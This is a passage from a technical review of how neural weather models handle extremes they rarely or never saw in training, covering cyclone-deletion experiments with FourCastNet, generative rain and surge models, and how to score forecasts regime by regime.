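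Underestimates are especially dangerous. A forecaster using noTC would have expected a moderate hurricane. Nearly all the forecasts from the 51 initial states and five training runs were wrong in the same way, so the forecaster would have had no warning that they were unreliable.

Standard scores would not have revealed the problem. Full, Rand and noTC had similar errors for wind and pressure patterns, both globally and in the tropics. They also forecast the tracks of Category 5 storms similarly well. A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, and these winds are not rare.

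### A side effect of the deletion

Cutting a time series at an intensity threshold biases the remaining data toward weakening storms, which may account for part of noTC's failure. Suppose that half of storms at 990 hPa deepen to 984 hPa within six hours and the other half weaken to 996 hPa. The average next value is 990 hPa. The deletion removes every case in which a storm deepens past 988 hPa, including the state before it, so only the weakening storms remain. The average next value is then 996 hPa, and a network trained on squared error will forecast weakening for every storm at 990 hPa.

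The network would then be wrong about storms within its training range, and its errors just past the threshold would partly come from this distorted sample. Wet-biased rain datasets have a related problem, because their developers also select examples by what happened later. A real archive has the same distortion, but only for the few storms close to the record, whereas in noTC it affects all storms near 988 hPa, which are much more common.

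The supplement reports that noTC forecast weaker cyclones as accurately as Full did, but this does not settle the matter. That test used cyclones whose lowest ERA5 pressure was between 988 and 1,000 hPa, so they too had stopped short of the threshold. A better test would use all storms that reach, say, 992 hPa, whether or not they intensify further.

The side effect is probably not the whole explanation, since noTC was also wrong about storms well past the threshold, where it had no tropical examples. But the experiment both removes a regime and biases the sample at that regime's edge, so its results do not show how much each contributes.

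### Why mid-latitude storms did not help

The noTC training data contained many pressures below 988 hPa, because Sun and colleagues deleted states based only on tropical pressure and storms outside the tropics often reach such values. By the definition based on a variable's global range, noTC was therefore interpolating when it failed.

Tropical cyclones draw their energy from water vapor condensing in rising air, and their strongest winds blow close to the center. Mid-latitude storms draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air masses, and their winds have a different pattern. Sun and colleagues compared the joint distribution of pressure and surface wind in the tropics and between 40°N and 60°N. In the tropics, winds become markedly stronger as pressure falls below 1,000 hPa. In the northern band the relation is much looser, and low pressure often occurs with light winds.

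FourCastNet takes the whole state of the atmosphere as input, so a mid-latitude storm is not a useful example of a tropical cyclone just because its pressure is low. The noTC data had no examples that combined low pressure, high winds near the center and tropical surroundings. This supports the previous section's working definition of extrapolation, under which the training data have to cover the features that matter for a forecast.

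### Strong storms from another ocean

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean basin did help. The noWP and noNA versions forecast strengthening for all the Category 5 storms in the basin missing from their strong-cyclone training data, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. Sun and colleagues found this transfer between basins surprising because the inputs implicitly contain information about location, which a network could use to learn separate rules for each ocean. Scher and Messori's networks had done something similar with the two wings. FourCastNet apparently learned something about strong cyclones that carries over from one basin to another, which makes this a case of translocation.

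The transfer was incomplete, since noWP and noNA did worse than Full. Sun and colleagues suggest that this was because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. This is plausible for noWP, since western Pacific cyclones accounted for about 51% of the deletions in noTC. It is less convincing for noNA, which lost accuracy in the Atlantic even though North Atlantic cyclones accounted for only about 9% of those deletions. This suggests that local examples have some benefit beyond adding to the total number of examples, but the evidence is weak because the test included only four Atlantic storms.

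*FAST-ML* (2026) reports another case of transfer between basins. FAST-ML forecasts cyclone intensity by combining machine learning with physical equations for how a storm strengthens or weakens. It was trained only on North Atlantic storms but kept its skill in the eastern Pacific, perhaps partly because the equations are the same in both oceans.

### A test of physical balance

Neural forecasters do not solve the equations of motion, so one might expect noTC to fail because it breaks a physical law that Full has learned. Sun and colleagues tested this with the gradient-wind balance, which strong cyclones approximately satisfy above the lowest layer of the atmosphere:

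g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's center, V the speed of the wind circling it, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a factor for the Earth's rotation that depends on latitude. The left side is the inward push from the lower pressure at the center. The right side is the sum of the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, which push outward. At 20°N, with a wind of 50 m/s at 50 km from the center, the right side is about 0.0525 m/s², so the pressure surface must rise about 5.4 m per kilometer away from the center.

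Sun and colleagues compared the wind each model forecast with the wind implied by its forecast pressure field. In ERA5, the actual and implied winds matched at all distances from the storm's center. In the forecasts from both Full and noTC, they disagreed within about 200 km of the center. The implied wind had roughly the right strength but peaked too far out.

Full's forecasts were no more consistent with the balance between pressure and wind than noTC's, yet Full predicted Category 5 storms far better. A lack of balance therefore cannot explain why noTC failed, and Sun and colleagues doubt that imposing the balance during training would be enough to make a model forecast unseen storms. The result also shows that a model can forecast a storm's central pressure well without getting the relation between pressure and wind right.

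### Generating storms beyond the training range

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result for rain. Its model, StormGen, was trained on hourly rain maps of southeast Texas from 2015 to 2024, with 3 km spacing. The maps come from HRRR, an American weather-model product, so they are not direct measurements. StormGen takes the first hours of a storm and a description of the desired storm, such as its duration and peak rain rate, and generates many versions of the remaining hours.

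To test extrapolation, Tsao and colleagues set a boundary beyond which storms had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rain rate, and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey in August 2017. They then generated 32 versions of each excluded storm. Many of these lay beyond the boundary, some near the longest and most intense excluded storms. For a typical excluded storm, 34.4% of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rain rate, and this share did not fall systematically for more severe storms.

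In the hardest case, Hurricane Harvey, StormGen received one hour of rain from about the time of landfall and generated 64 continuations. Over the next 24 hours, the median rainfall averaged over two watersheds north of downtown Houston was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in HRRR. A tenth of the continuations exceeded about 460 mm. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to produce storms that are too long and too wet, and that the frequency and size of its storms need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities.

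StormGen had an advantage that FourCastNet lacked. For the excluded storms, Tsao and colleagues did not supply the true duration or intensity, but they did instruct the model to generate a storm of an "extreme" regime, which they had defined from the training data. A forecaster has to work out for itself whether an extreme is coming. If k stands for the regime that a storm turns out to belong to, the forecast can be split into two parts:

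p(rain | start) = Σ_k P(k | start) × p(rain | start, k)

The probability of heavy rain depends on how likely each regime is, given how the storm begins, and on the distribution of rain within each regime. The StormGen experiment tests only the second of these, for the extreme regime, because it tells the model which regime to generate. Suppose that 2% of storms that begin like Harvey become extreme, and that 60% of the extreme ones bring more than 200 mm. Extreme storms then add only 1.2 percentage points to the probability of more than 200 mm, even if every storm StormGen generates in its extreme setting looks realistic.

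The two experiments also had different criteria for success. Sun and colleagues checked whether the forecasts followed a particular storm, while Tsao and colleagues checked whether some of the generated storms resembled it. A generator that produces a wide range of severe storms can pass the StormGen test without being a good forecaster. Judging StormGen as a forecaster would also require running it on the beginnings of ordinary storms, without specifying the regime, and counting how often it generated an extreme one.

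The results therefore do not contradict each other, but StormGen does refute the claim that a neural network can never produce anything more extreme than its training examples. Its design probably helps, because the network works with the square root of the rain rate, so a 20% rise in its output, from 10 to 12, raises the rain rate by 44%, from 100 to 144 mm per hour. The boundary also applied to combinations of duration and peak intensity, so the training storms may have included some that were very long or very intense, but not both.

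*SurgeGen* (2026) trained a model to generate maps of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a cyclone drives ashore. The training storms went up to Category 4, and the test storms were Category 5. In the paper's comparison of designs, SurgeGen's error rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.751 inside the training distribution to 5.050 outside it. A method based on decision trees was almost as accurate inside the distribution, at 0.796, but its error rose to 20.00 outside it. Such methods have little ability to predict outcomes beyond those they were trained on, so their failure resembles that of the LSTMs with a ceiling on runoff.

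### Rain in regions absent from training

Researchers can withhold places from training instead of intensities. *RainShift* (Harder, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to turn coarse ERA5 data into finer rain maps with a spacing of about 10 km, using satellite estimates as the target. This task, called downscaling, is easier than forecasting in one respect, because the input already includes ERA5's rainfall for the same hour.

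The networks trained on data from 2001 to 2020 in up to 12 regions with plentiful good observations, such as western North America. They were then tested on 2021 and 2022 in six other regions, mostly in the Global South. For comparison, other networks trained directly on each test region. Forecasts were scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of forecasts with what happened and equals the absolute error when there is only one forecast. Lower scores are better. The table shows the results in mm per hour for the generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces a range of possible rain maps.

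| Test region | Simple interpolation of ERA5 | GAN trained on western North America | GAN trained on all 12 regions | GAN trained on the test region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Horn | 0.120 | 0.075 | 0.070 | 0.077 |
| Amazon Basin | 0.258 | 0.179 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| West Africa | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| Horn of Africa | 0.084 | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.053 |
| Tibetan Plateau | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
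| Melanesia | 0.434 | 0.326 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

The GAN beat simple interpolation everywhere, even when it was trained on a single distant region. In West Africa, however, the GAN trained on a distant region scored 29% worse than the one trained locally. Training on all 12 regions closed most of the gap, and it gave better results than local training in the Amazon and at Cape Horn. Adding regions did not always help on the Tibetan Plateau or in the Horn of Africa.

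Another network, a ResNet that gives a single answer instead of a range, was trained on western North America and tested on the Tibetan Plateau. Its average error there was 18,113 mm per hour, while the plateau's rainfall averages 0.02 mm per hour in the satellite data. On this unfamiliar input, the network produced absurd values instead of values like those in its training data. Harder and colleagues attribute the failure to limited training data and to the plateau being much drier than the training region.

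They repaired it without retraining by changing the input. Their method, quantile mapping, replaces each rainfall value with the value of the same rank in the training region:

x′ = F_train⁻¹(F_target(x))

where F is the share of values at or below a given amount. If a certain rain rate is heavier than 95% of values on the plateau, the network receives the rate that is heavier than 95% of values in western North America. The ResNet's error on the plateau fell to 0.025, about the same as with local training. At Cape Horn, where the rainfall distributions were already similar, the mapping made the ResNet and the GAN worse.

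RainShift supports the cross-basin finding that networks can apply much of what they learn in one place to another. But its scores are averages over all hours and mostly reflect ordinary rain, so they do not show how the networks handle the heaviest rain in a new region.

### How far the cyclone result carries

The best evidence that neural forecasters cannot extrapolate to stronger storms comes from FourCastNet, an early model that uses far fewer variables than GraphCast and issues a single forecast for each initial state. Sun and colleagues made the differences between initial states a tenth of the size used in ECMWF's own system, so the 51 forecasts do not represent the full range of possible outcomes. A neural ensemble trained to reproduce that range might give an unseen Category 5 storm at least a small probability. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail too because those models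 learn in much the same way, but they describe the wider implications as speculative.

Newer models forecast cyclones well when their training data include strong ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that two operational neural ensembles improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This result does not test extrapolation to stronger storms. Van Velthoven and colleagues report favorable results for ensembles beyond local records, but these do not test it either, because similar weather may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. Those ensembles may be more comparable to noWP than to noTC.

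The experiment also uses only ERA5 data, in which cyclones are weaker than real ones. The noTC result shows that FourCastNet could not extrapolate from ERA5's weaker cyclones to its strongest ones, but it is less informative about real wind speeds and pressures. Messori and colleagues note that conclusions about cyclone intensity can reverse depending on whether researchers check forecasts against ERA5 or against best-track data, the storm records that experts compile after the event.

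The size of the deletion matters too. Sun and colleagues removed Categories 3 to 5 and tested on Category 5, which left a gap of at least 18 hPa between noTC's training storms and its test storms. A model in real use is trained on every storm in its archive, and the next record may exceed the strongest of them only slightly. The Lorenz experiment with the missing wing tip suggests that extrapolating across small gaps is easier. Removing only Category 5 storms from FourCastNet's training data would be a more realistic test, but none of the five versions was trained this way.

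Climate simulations allow a more natural way of withholding extremes. *Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) uses a 1,000-year simulation of a stable climate. The researchers trained a generator of heat maps on a random 36-year stretch, about the length of the ERA5 record, and compared the extremes it produced with those in 660 other years. They repeated this with six different stretches. Each stretch lacks some extremes by chance, as a real archive does, so no artificial cut distorts the data near a threshold. The drawback is that the reference data come from a climate model.

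Sun and colleagues also considered remedies. Giving rare events more weight in training can help only if the archive contains them. They see more promise in adding strong storms from physics-based simulations to the training data. Researchers could use fast neural forecasts to pick out the simulations heading toward an extreme, then run those with the physics-based model. It remains unclear how to place a simulated storm in a realistic global weather state without causing unphysical forecasts.

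## How to score forecasts regime by regime

Leaving strong cyclones out of FourCastNet's training data barely changed its global scores, so finding a weakness in a rare regime requires scoring that regime separately. For extremes, averaging errors over only the cases in which the regime occurred makes exaggerated forecasts look better than good ones.

### Counting events

Suppose the event is rain of at least 10 mm/h in a pixel. A hit (H) is an event that the model forecast, a miss (M) is an event that it did not forecast, and a false alarm (F) is a forecast with no event. The RainPro-8 comparison used two scores based on these counts:

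frequency bias = (H + F) / (H + M)

critical success index (CSI) = H / (H + F + M)

A model with a frequency bias of 1 may still forecast the event at the wrong times or places, and the CSI does not show whether misses or false alarms are more common. If an event occurs 100 times, a model with 30 hits and 70 false alarms has a frequency bias of 1 and a CSI of 0.18. A model with 60 hits and 240 false alarms has the same CSI but a frequency bias of 3.

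The CSI also depends on how common the event is. If an event occurs in a share s of cases, random forecasts that predict it as often as it occurs have a CSI of about s/(2 − s). That is 0.33 for an event that occurs half the time and 0.026 for one that occurs 5% of the time. CSI values are therefore not directly comparable between light and heavy rain, or between datasets with different shares of rain.

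Squared error has a different weakness, the double penalty. If a model forecasts a 10 mm/h shower one pixel too far east, it makes a squared error of 100 where it put the shower and another 100 where the shower fell. A model that forecasts no rain makes only the second error. Messori and colleagues note that the double penalty favors the smooth fields typical of single neural forecasts.

### Scoring probabilities

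An ensemble gives an event a probability p, the share of its members in which the event occurs. The Brier score is the average of

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance of a record is 20%, a forecast of 20% has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a forecast of 0% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A score is proper if, as here, no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The CSI is not proper.

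The Brier score covers one threshold. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up Brier scores over all thresholds z:

CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble with members x_1 to x_M, this equals

(1/M) Σ_i |x_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j|.

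The first term is the members' average distance from the observation, and the second rewards spread among them. Small ensembles score slightly worse than large ones from the same model. Van Velthoven and colleagues, whose ensembles had 32 to 64 members, corrected for this by replacing M² with M(M − 1).

The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only errors beyond a threshold u:

twCRPS = ∫ from u to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

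Replacing every forecast and observed value below u with u and then computing the ordinary CRPS gives the same result. Metzl and colleagues used this score for radar reflectivity with a threshold of 10 dBZ, which marks rain. Their data go down to −32.5 dBZ where the radar detects no echo, so the ordinary CRPS would mostly reflect differences between dry values.

### A 40 °C record, scored twice

Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate these scores with a place whose record high is 40 °C. The forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, so it gives an 84% chance of breaking the record. The table compares its scores with those of two simpler forecasts for two possible outcomes.

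| Forecast and score | 43 °C occurs | 38 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 41 °C, spread 1 °C: Brier score for exceeding 40 °C | 0.025 | 0.708 |
| Mean 41 °C, spread 1 °C: CRPS | 1.453 | 2.437 |
| Mean 41 °C, spread 1 °C: twCRPS above 40 °C | 1.446 | 0.595 |
| Exactly 41 °C: twCRPS above 40 °C | 2 | 1 |
| Certain that the record stands: twCRPS above 40 °C | 3 | 0 |

When 43 °C occurs, almost all of the forecast's error lies above the 40 °C record, so the two versions of the CRPS are nearly equal. When 38 °C occurs, the threshold-weighted score drops the part of the error below 40 °C but still penalizes the false alarm. The penalty would be the same at 39.9 °C, because the score ignores differences below the record.

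The forecast that rules out a record scores perfectly on the cooler day and worst on the hotter one. If these were the only two possible temperatures, the forecast with a mean of 41 °C and a spread of 1 °C would have the better expected score whenever the chance of 43 °C was more than 28%. Scoring both days makes this comparison fair.

Raising the threshold always lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. On the 38 °C day, moving the threshold from 40 to 42 °C cuts the twCRPS from 0.595 to 0.007, although the forecast is the same. Researchers therefore usually report a skill score,

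skill = 1 − (model's score / reference forecast's score),

with both scores at the same threshold. The reference is often climatology, which means forecasting the historical frequencies. But climatology gives no chance at all to anything beyond the record, so Van Velthoven and colleagues used ECMWF's physics-based ensemble instead. They also reported the ordinary CRPS, because the twCRPS cannot distinguish forecasts that differ only below the threshold.

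### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how, when people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy and a skilled forecaster who gives honest probabilities looks bad.

A small model shows the size of the effect. Let the outcome be the sum of a signal that the forecaster can know and noise that nobody can predict:

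Y = S + N

S and N are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best possible single forecast is S, the conditional mean, and its average error over all cases is zero.

Now keep only the cases in which Y exceeded 2, about 8% of the total. S and N have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of any given outcome. The average shortfall of the forecast is therefore half the average outcome in the selected cases:

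E[Y − S | Y > c] = ½ E[Y | Y > c] = (1/√2) × φ(c/√2) / (1 − Φ(c/√2)),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For c = 2, the average outcome is 2.64 and the average forecast is 1.32, so the perfect forecast is too low by 1.32. For c = 3, it is too low by 1.75. A shortfall that grows with the severity of the event is therefore not evidence that a model has hit a limit.

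A forecaster can exploit this by adding 1.32 to every forecast. The shift lowers the mean squared error from 2.32 to 0.58 among outcomes above 2, but raises it from 1 to 2.74 over all cases.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal for probability forecasts. Their "extremist" forecast added 2.5 to every value of a perfect forecast. Over all cases, its CRPS was 2.05, compared with 0.46 for the perfect forecast, but among the top 5% of outcomes it scored better, at 0.79 against 0.96. With a threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases, the perfect forecast again scored better, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. The reversal is strongest when the weather is hard to predict, and when the signal is strong enough, the perfect forecast scores better even on the selected cases.

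Selection can also be partial. If the test set includes an outcome y with probability w(y), and the true density is g(y), the forecast with the best expected score has the density

f(y) ∝ w(y) g(y).

Suppose the true chance of rain is 10% and a test set keeps every rainy case but only 5% of dry ones. The forecast that scores best on that test set is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. Test sets biased towards wet cases therefore reward forecasts that overstate the chance of rain, but weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability can correct this if those probabilities are known.

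If a test set contains only extremes that occurred, developers who use it to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that exaggerates, even if they don't intend to. Case studies carry a similar risk because researchers usually choose storms and heatwaves that happened. Messori and colleagues list case selection among the reasons why studies of extremes disagree.

### Splitting by what is known in advance

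The remedy is to define the regime using only information available when the forecast is issued, such as the season, the place, the initial state of the atmosphere or the forecast value itself. In the model above, if we select the cases in which S exceeded 2, the perfect forecast has an average error of zero because the noise still averages out. A forecaster that adds 1.32 to everything is too high by an average of 1.32 in those cases, which is its true bias.

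*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) splits rainfall forecasts for Africa by season, elevation and whether a place is usually wet or dry. It compares GraphCast and two neural ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, after applying the same statistical correction to all four. The neural models did better in wet regions, and the physics-based ensemble did better in dry, high areas, where its finer grid represents mountains better. The median advantage of the neural models was about 5%. Some test years overlapped with the data used to fine-tune the neural models, which may have helped them slightly.

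Splitting by forecast value needs more care when ranking two models. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two systems only on heavy rain of at least 20 mm in an hour. If a case counts when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect to beat the first, which adds a favorable case to the sample. If only the first system's forecasts determine which cases count, its developers can forecast 19.9 mm to keep a case out of the comparison.

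The other safe approach is to keep every case and put the emphasis in the score. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this for probability forecasts, provided that researchers fix the threshold in advance. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious equivalent for single forecasts, but Taggart later found one by splitting the squared error into a part below a threshold a and a part above it. The upper part is

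(y − a)² [y ≥ a] − (x − a)² [x ≥ a] − 2(y − x)(x − a) [x ≥ a]

for a forecast x and an outcome y, where each square bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a forecast of 41 °C and a threshold of 40 °C, an outcome of 43 °C gives 4, the whole squared error. An outcome of 38 °C gives 5 out of a squared error of 9, so the false alarm still counts. The conditional mean minimizes the expected value of each part. In Taggart's simulated example, two systems had almost the same mean squared error, but splitting it showed that one was better below the threshold and the other above it.

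### Legitimate uses of a split by outcome

Grouping cases by observed outcome can show how a model behaves, but it should not decide which model has more skill. *Vernier* (2026) presents a neural model of surface weather at scales below a kilometer and groups cases by observed value to show that the single forecast and the ensemble mean both underestimated strong winds and hot conditions. To rank the models, the paper uses the threshold-weighted CRPS over all cases. The ensemble beat both the single forecast and the physics-based HRRR at every threshold shown, so it forecast extremes better even though its mean underestimated them.

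A split by outcome can also show whether a model's forecasts distinguish severe events from milder ones. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) covers only cases in which rain exceeded the 70th percentile of the local climate, and tests whether forecasts distinguished those above the 95th. The test measures discrimination by comparing the hit rate among events with the false alarm rate among non-events. Adding a constant to every forecast does not change the result, because the order of the forecasts stays the same, so the test cannot detect forecasts that are uniformly too high. Lerch and colleagues warn that discrimination alone is not enough.

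A third use is to find where a difference in scores comes from. Van Velthoven and colleagues split the average twCRPS into a contribution from cases that broke the record and one from cases that did not, dividing both by the total number of cases. The two parts add up to the average twCRPS, which is a proper score, so they show whether a model improved by forecasting records better or by raising fewer false alarms.

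### Rain classes in three studies

Most studies that report errors by rain class sort cases by observed rainfall. An early example is *Short-term precipitation prediction using deep learning* (Chen and Wang, 2021), which trained a network to predict the next day's rain over the contiguous United States from a single snapshot of the atmosphere. Global models have since overtaken it. The network's overall root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 4.64 mm per day, compared with 4.78 for a 24-hour forecast from an ECMWF model. It did very well for light rain of 1 to 10 mm per day, but its errors grew for moderate rain and again for heavy rain above 25 mm, mainly because it forecast too little.

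Chen and Wang attribute this to the training data, in which about 21% of cases had light rain and fewer than 7% had heavier rain. Scarcity may have contributed, but even a perfect conditional mean would show the same pattern because of the forecaster's dilemma. When Chen and Wang adjusted the output to produce more heavy rain, the heavy-rain errors fell to about the level of the ECMWF forecast or below. The overall RMSE rose to 4.82 because the light-rain forecasts got worse.

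*RainCheck* (Alve, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) forecasts rain at 35 stations in Bangladesh one day ahead, mostly with decision-tree methods rather than neural networks. Heavy rain (at least 44 mm) fell on 4.0% of test days. A regression trained to minimise squared error predicted at least 44 mm on only 11% of those days. One would expect this because such a regression estimates the conditional mean, which can stay below 44 mm on days with a substantial risk of heavy rain.

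A classifier trained to predict the probability of heavy rain did better, with a Brier score 5.3% lower than climatology's. Alve and colleagues chose the warning threshold that worked best on the test data, a probability of 18%. At that threshold the classifier caught 37% of heavy-rain days, and 27% of its warnings were correct. These figures imply a frequency bias of about 1.4, meaning it predicted heavy rain about 1.4 times as often as it occurred. The regression's low detection rate was therefore partly due to its training target, but even the classifier had limited skill.

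Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *Generative and deterministic deep learning models comparison for fine-scale precipitation retrievals*. Their models estimate current rain over France from satellite images rather than forecasting it, but the scoring problem is the same. The table compares a U-Net, a common image network, trained on squared error with a diffusion model, which draws one possible rain map at random. The shares of squared error are calculated from their figures.

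| Observed rain (mm/h) | Share of test pixels | U-Net bias | U-Net RMSE | Share of U-Net's total squared error | Diffusion bias | Diffusion RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 73.7% | +0.11 | 0.36 | 4% | +0.16 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 to 2.5 | 21.5% | −0.08 | 0.92 | 8% | −0.29 | 1.40 |
| 2.5 to 10 | 4.3% | −2.57 | 3.35 | 21% | −3.54 | 4.41 |
| 10 to 50 | 0.36% | −13.20 | 15.36 | 38% | −15.74 | 17.73 |
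| 50 or more | 0.014% | −62.35 | 67.96 | 29% | −73.35 | 78.34 |

Bias here is the average error in mm/h, not the frequency bias. Both models estimate slightly too much rain where it was dry and far too little where it rained heavily. Some of this is unavoidable, since even a perfect forecast looks too high when we select low outcomes and too low when we select high ones. The underestimates for heavy rain are still very large. Meignin and colleagues attribute them mainly to the satellite images, which show cloud tops and give little information about the rain below.

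Comparing the two models by rain class is also misleading. In the signal-plus-noise model, when outcomes exceed 2, a random draw from the correct distribution falls short by 1.32 on average, the same as the conditional mean, but has a higher mean squared error (3.32 against 2.32). A perfect generative model would therefore look worse than the U-Net in every such class. Yet Meignin and colleagues found that their generative models reproduced the overall frequency of heavy rain better than the U-Net did.

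But the diffusion models often put the rain in the wrong place, which comparing rain frequencies doesn't show. The average of many draws from a perfect generative model approaches the conditional mean, so its RMSE should match that of a good U-Net. Averaging 50 draws from the diffusion models gave an overall RMSE of 1.64 or 1.68, depending on the version, compared with 1.50 for the U-Net.

Meignin and colleagues selected test images in a way that over-represents rain, but they expected this to have only a modest effect on the overall RMSE because heavy rain remained rare. The table suggests a larger effect, since pixels with at least 10 mm/h make up less than 0.4% of the test set but account for two thirds of the U-Net's squared error. Halving the number of these pixels would cut its overall RMSE from 1.50 to about 1.23 without any change to the model.

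### Few events, many grid cells

Regimes that are rare in training are usually rare in testing too. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored forecasts of 2022 weather on land, at almost 7,000 grid cells twice a day. They found 5,129 cases in which a cell broke its heat record. Only 610 broke it by more than one local standard deviation, and 28 by more than two. The other cases still count toward the proper score, but they test only whether a model avoids false alarms.

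Even 28 overstates the evidence, because cases from the same heatwave are not independent. If n cases all have a correlation r with each other, their average is as uncertain as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent cases. With n = 28 and r = 0.5, that is about two.

A block bootstrap accounts for this dependence. Metzl and colleagues divided their test season into 27 blocks of seven days and drew 27 blocks at random with replacement. They recalculated every score from the drawn blocks, repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two models, they used the same draws, so a difficult week counted equally for both. Keeping whole weeks together preserves the links between neighboring pixels and between successive hours.

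Alve and colleagues resampled whole years instead, which also captures differences between years, but they had only ten test years. Neither method can make up for a lack of events in the test data. If a regime occurred in only three of 27 weeks, about 4% of the resamples would contain none of those three weeks, and an interval based on so few events is unreliable.

The Diebold–Mariano test is a common alternative. It divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error, allowing for correlation between successive forecasts. Nath and colleagues applied it separately at every grid cell. With thousands of cells, a 5% significance level produces hundreds of apparent differences by chance, so a map of significant cells needs a correction for multiple testing.

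Focusing a score on extremes does not necessarily make a test more sensitive. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests with threshold-weighted scores were generally no better at finding the superior forecast than tests with ordinary scores. The lack of a significant difference between two models' tail scores is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good.

### A template for reporting results by regime

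A results table should give each regime's definition, its share of the training data, the number of independent events or periods in the test, the bias, a proper score and an interval. The example below uses the *RainCheck* results for rain one day ahead. Its score is the Brier skill score, the skill formula above applied to Brier scores with climatology as the reference.

| Regime | Share of data | Test sample | Frequency bias | Brier skill | 95% interval |
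|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain of 1 mm or more, all days | 31% of station-days | 120,172 station-days in 10 years | missing | 0.074 | 0.064 to 0.088 |
| Rain of 44 mm or more, all days | 4.0% of test days | the same 120,172 station-days, about 4,800 of them with heavy rain | 1.4 at a warning threshold of 18% | 0.053 | 0.042 to 0.063 |
| Rain of 1 mm or more, June to September | 33% of the calendar | 9 full seasons | missing | 0.077 | missing |
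| Rain of 1 mm or more, October and November | 17% of the calendar | 9 seasons | missing | 0.110 | missing |

The first two rows use fixed thresholds and score every day, and the last two use seasons that a forecaster knows in advance, so none of them selects cases by outcome. The heavy-rain row should ideally also give the number of separate storms, since one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations. Skill looks higher in October and November than during the monsoon, but without uncertainty intervals it is unclear whether the difference is real. Whole-year skill ranged from 0.054 to 0.112 across test years, a wider gap than the one between the two seasons.

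## Light rain: experiments that change how often a regime is sampled

Researchers can also make a regime rarer or more common in the training data without removing it. Developers of rain nowcasting models routinely use wet-biased datasets, which overrepresent rain. Metzl and colleagues trained the same model on one such dataset and on a representative one. Wet-biased training made the model forecast somewhat more rain, but wet-biased testing had a much larger effect. It made a model that forecast light rain far too often appear to forecast it too rarely.

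### Why nowcasting datasets favor rain

Ravuri, Lenc and colleagues (2021) presented DGMR in *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* and selected its training examples with a method that later developers copied. About 89% of the grid cells in their British radar maps had no rain, and fewer than 0.4% had more than 4 mm/h, so a random sample would consist mostly of empty maps, which take computing time and add little to training. They accepted rainy sequences more often, which let them fit more useful examples into a training set of about 1.5 million.

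The table shows what selection did to their British test data for 2019. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Rain rate (mm/h) | Share of all grid cells | Share after selection | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rain | 89.18% | 69.14% | × 0.8 |
| up to 0.1 | 1.72% | 3.61% | × 2.1 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.96% | 16.18% | × 2.7 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.75% | 9.59% | × 3.5 |
| above 4 | 0.38% | 1.48% | × 3.9 |

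Every class of rain became more common, including the lightest, while dry weather became less common. The lightest class fell from 16% to 12% of rainy cells because heavier rain increased proportionally more.

Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, selected their training data in nearly the same way, because they wanted a model for extreme rain. They selected their main test set with a rule that favors heavy rain even more strongly.

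For *SEVIR*, Veillette, Samsi and Mattioli (2020) picked some storm events at random times, but favored places where the radar showed intense precipitation. They took the others from an American database of reported floods, hail, tornadoes and similar damage. They were concerned that uniform sampling would leave too few severe storms. Studies that reuse SEVIR inherit this mix of weather. Pablos Sarabia and colleagues kept the dry cases in their European data, but they also tested a version of their model on SEVIR.

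Some developers discard dry weather entirely. *A curated UK rain radar data set* (2025) rejects every sequence whose total rain falls below a threshold, on the grounds that people would not normally run a nowcasting model in dry weather. But that total includes the rain that a model has to forecast. A rule based only on the rain already on the radar would fit this purpose better, because a forecaster could apply it before issuing a forecast.

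### The acceptance formula

Metzl and colleagues adopted DGMR's rule, which gives each candidate sequence y a probability of entering the dataset:

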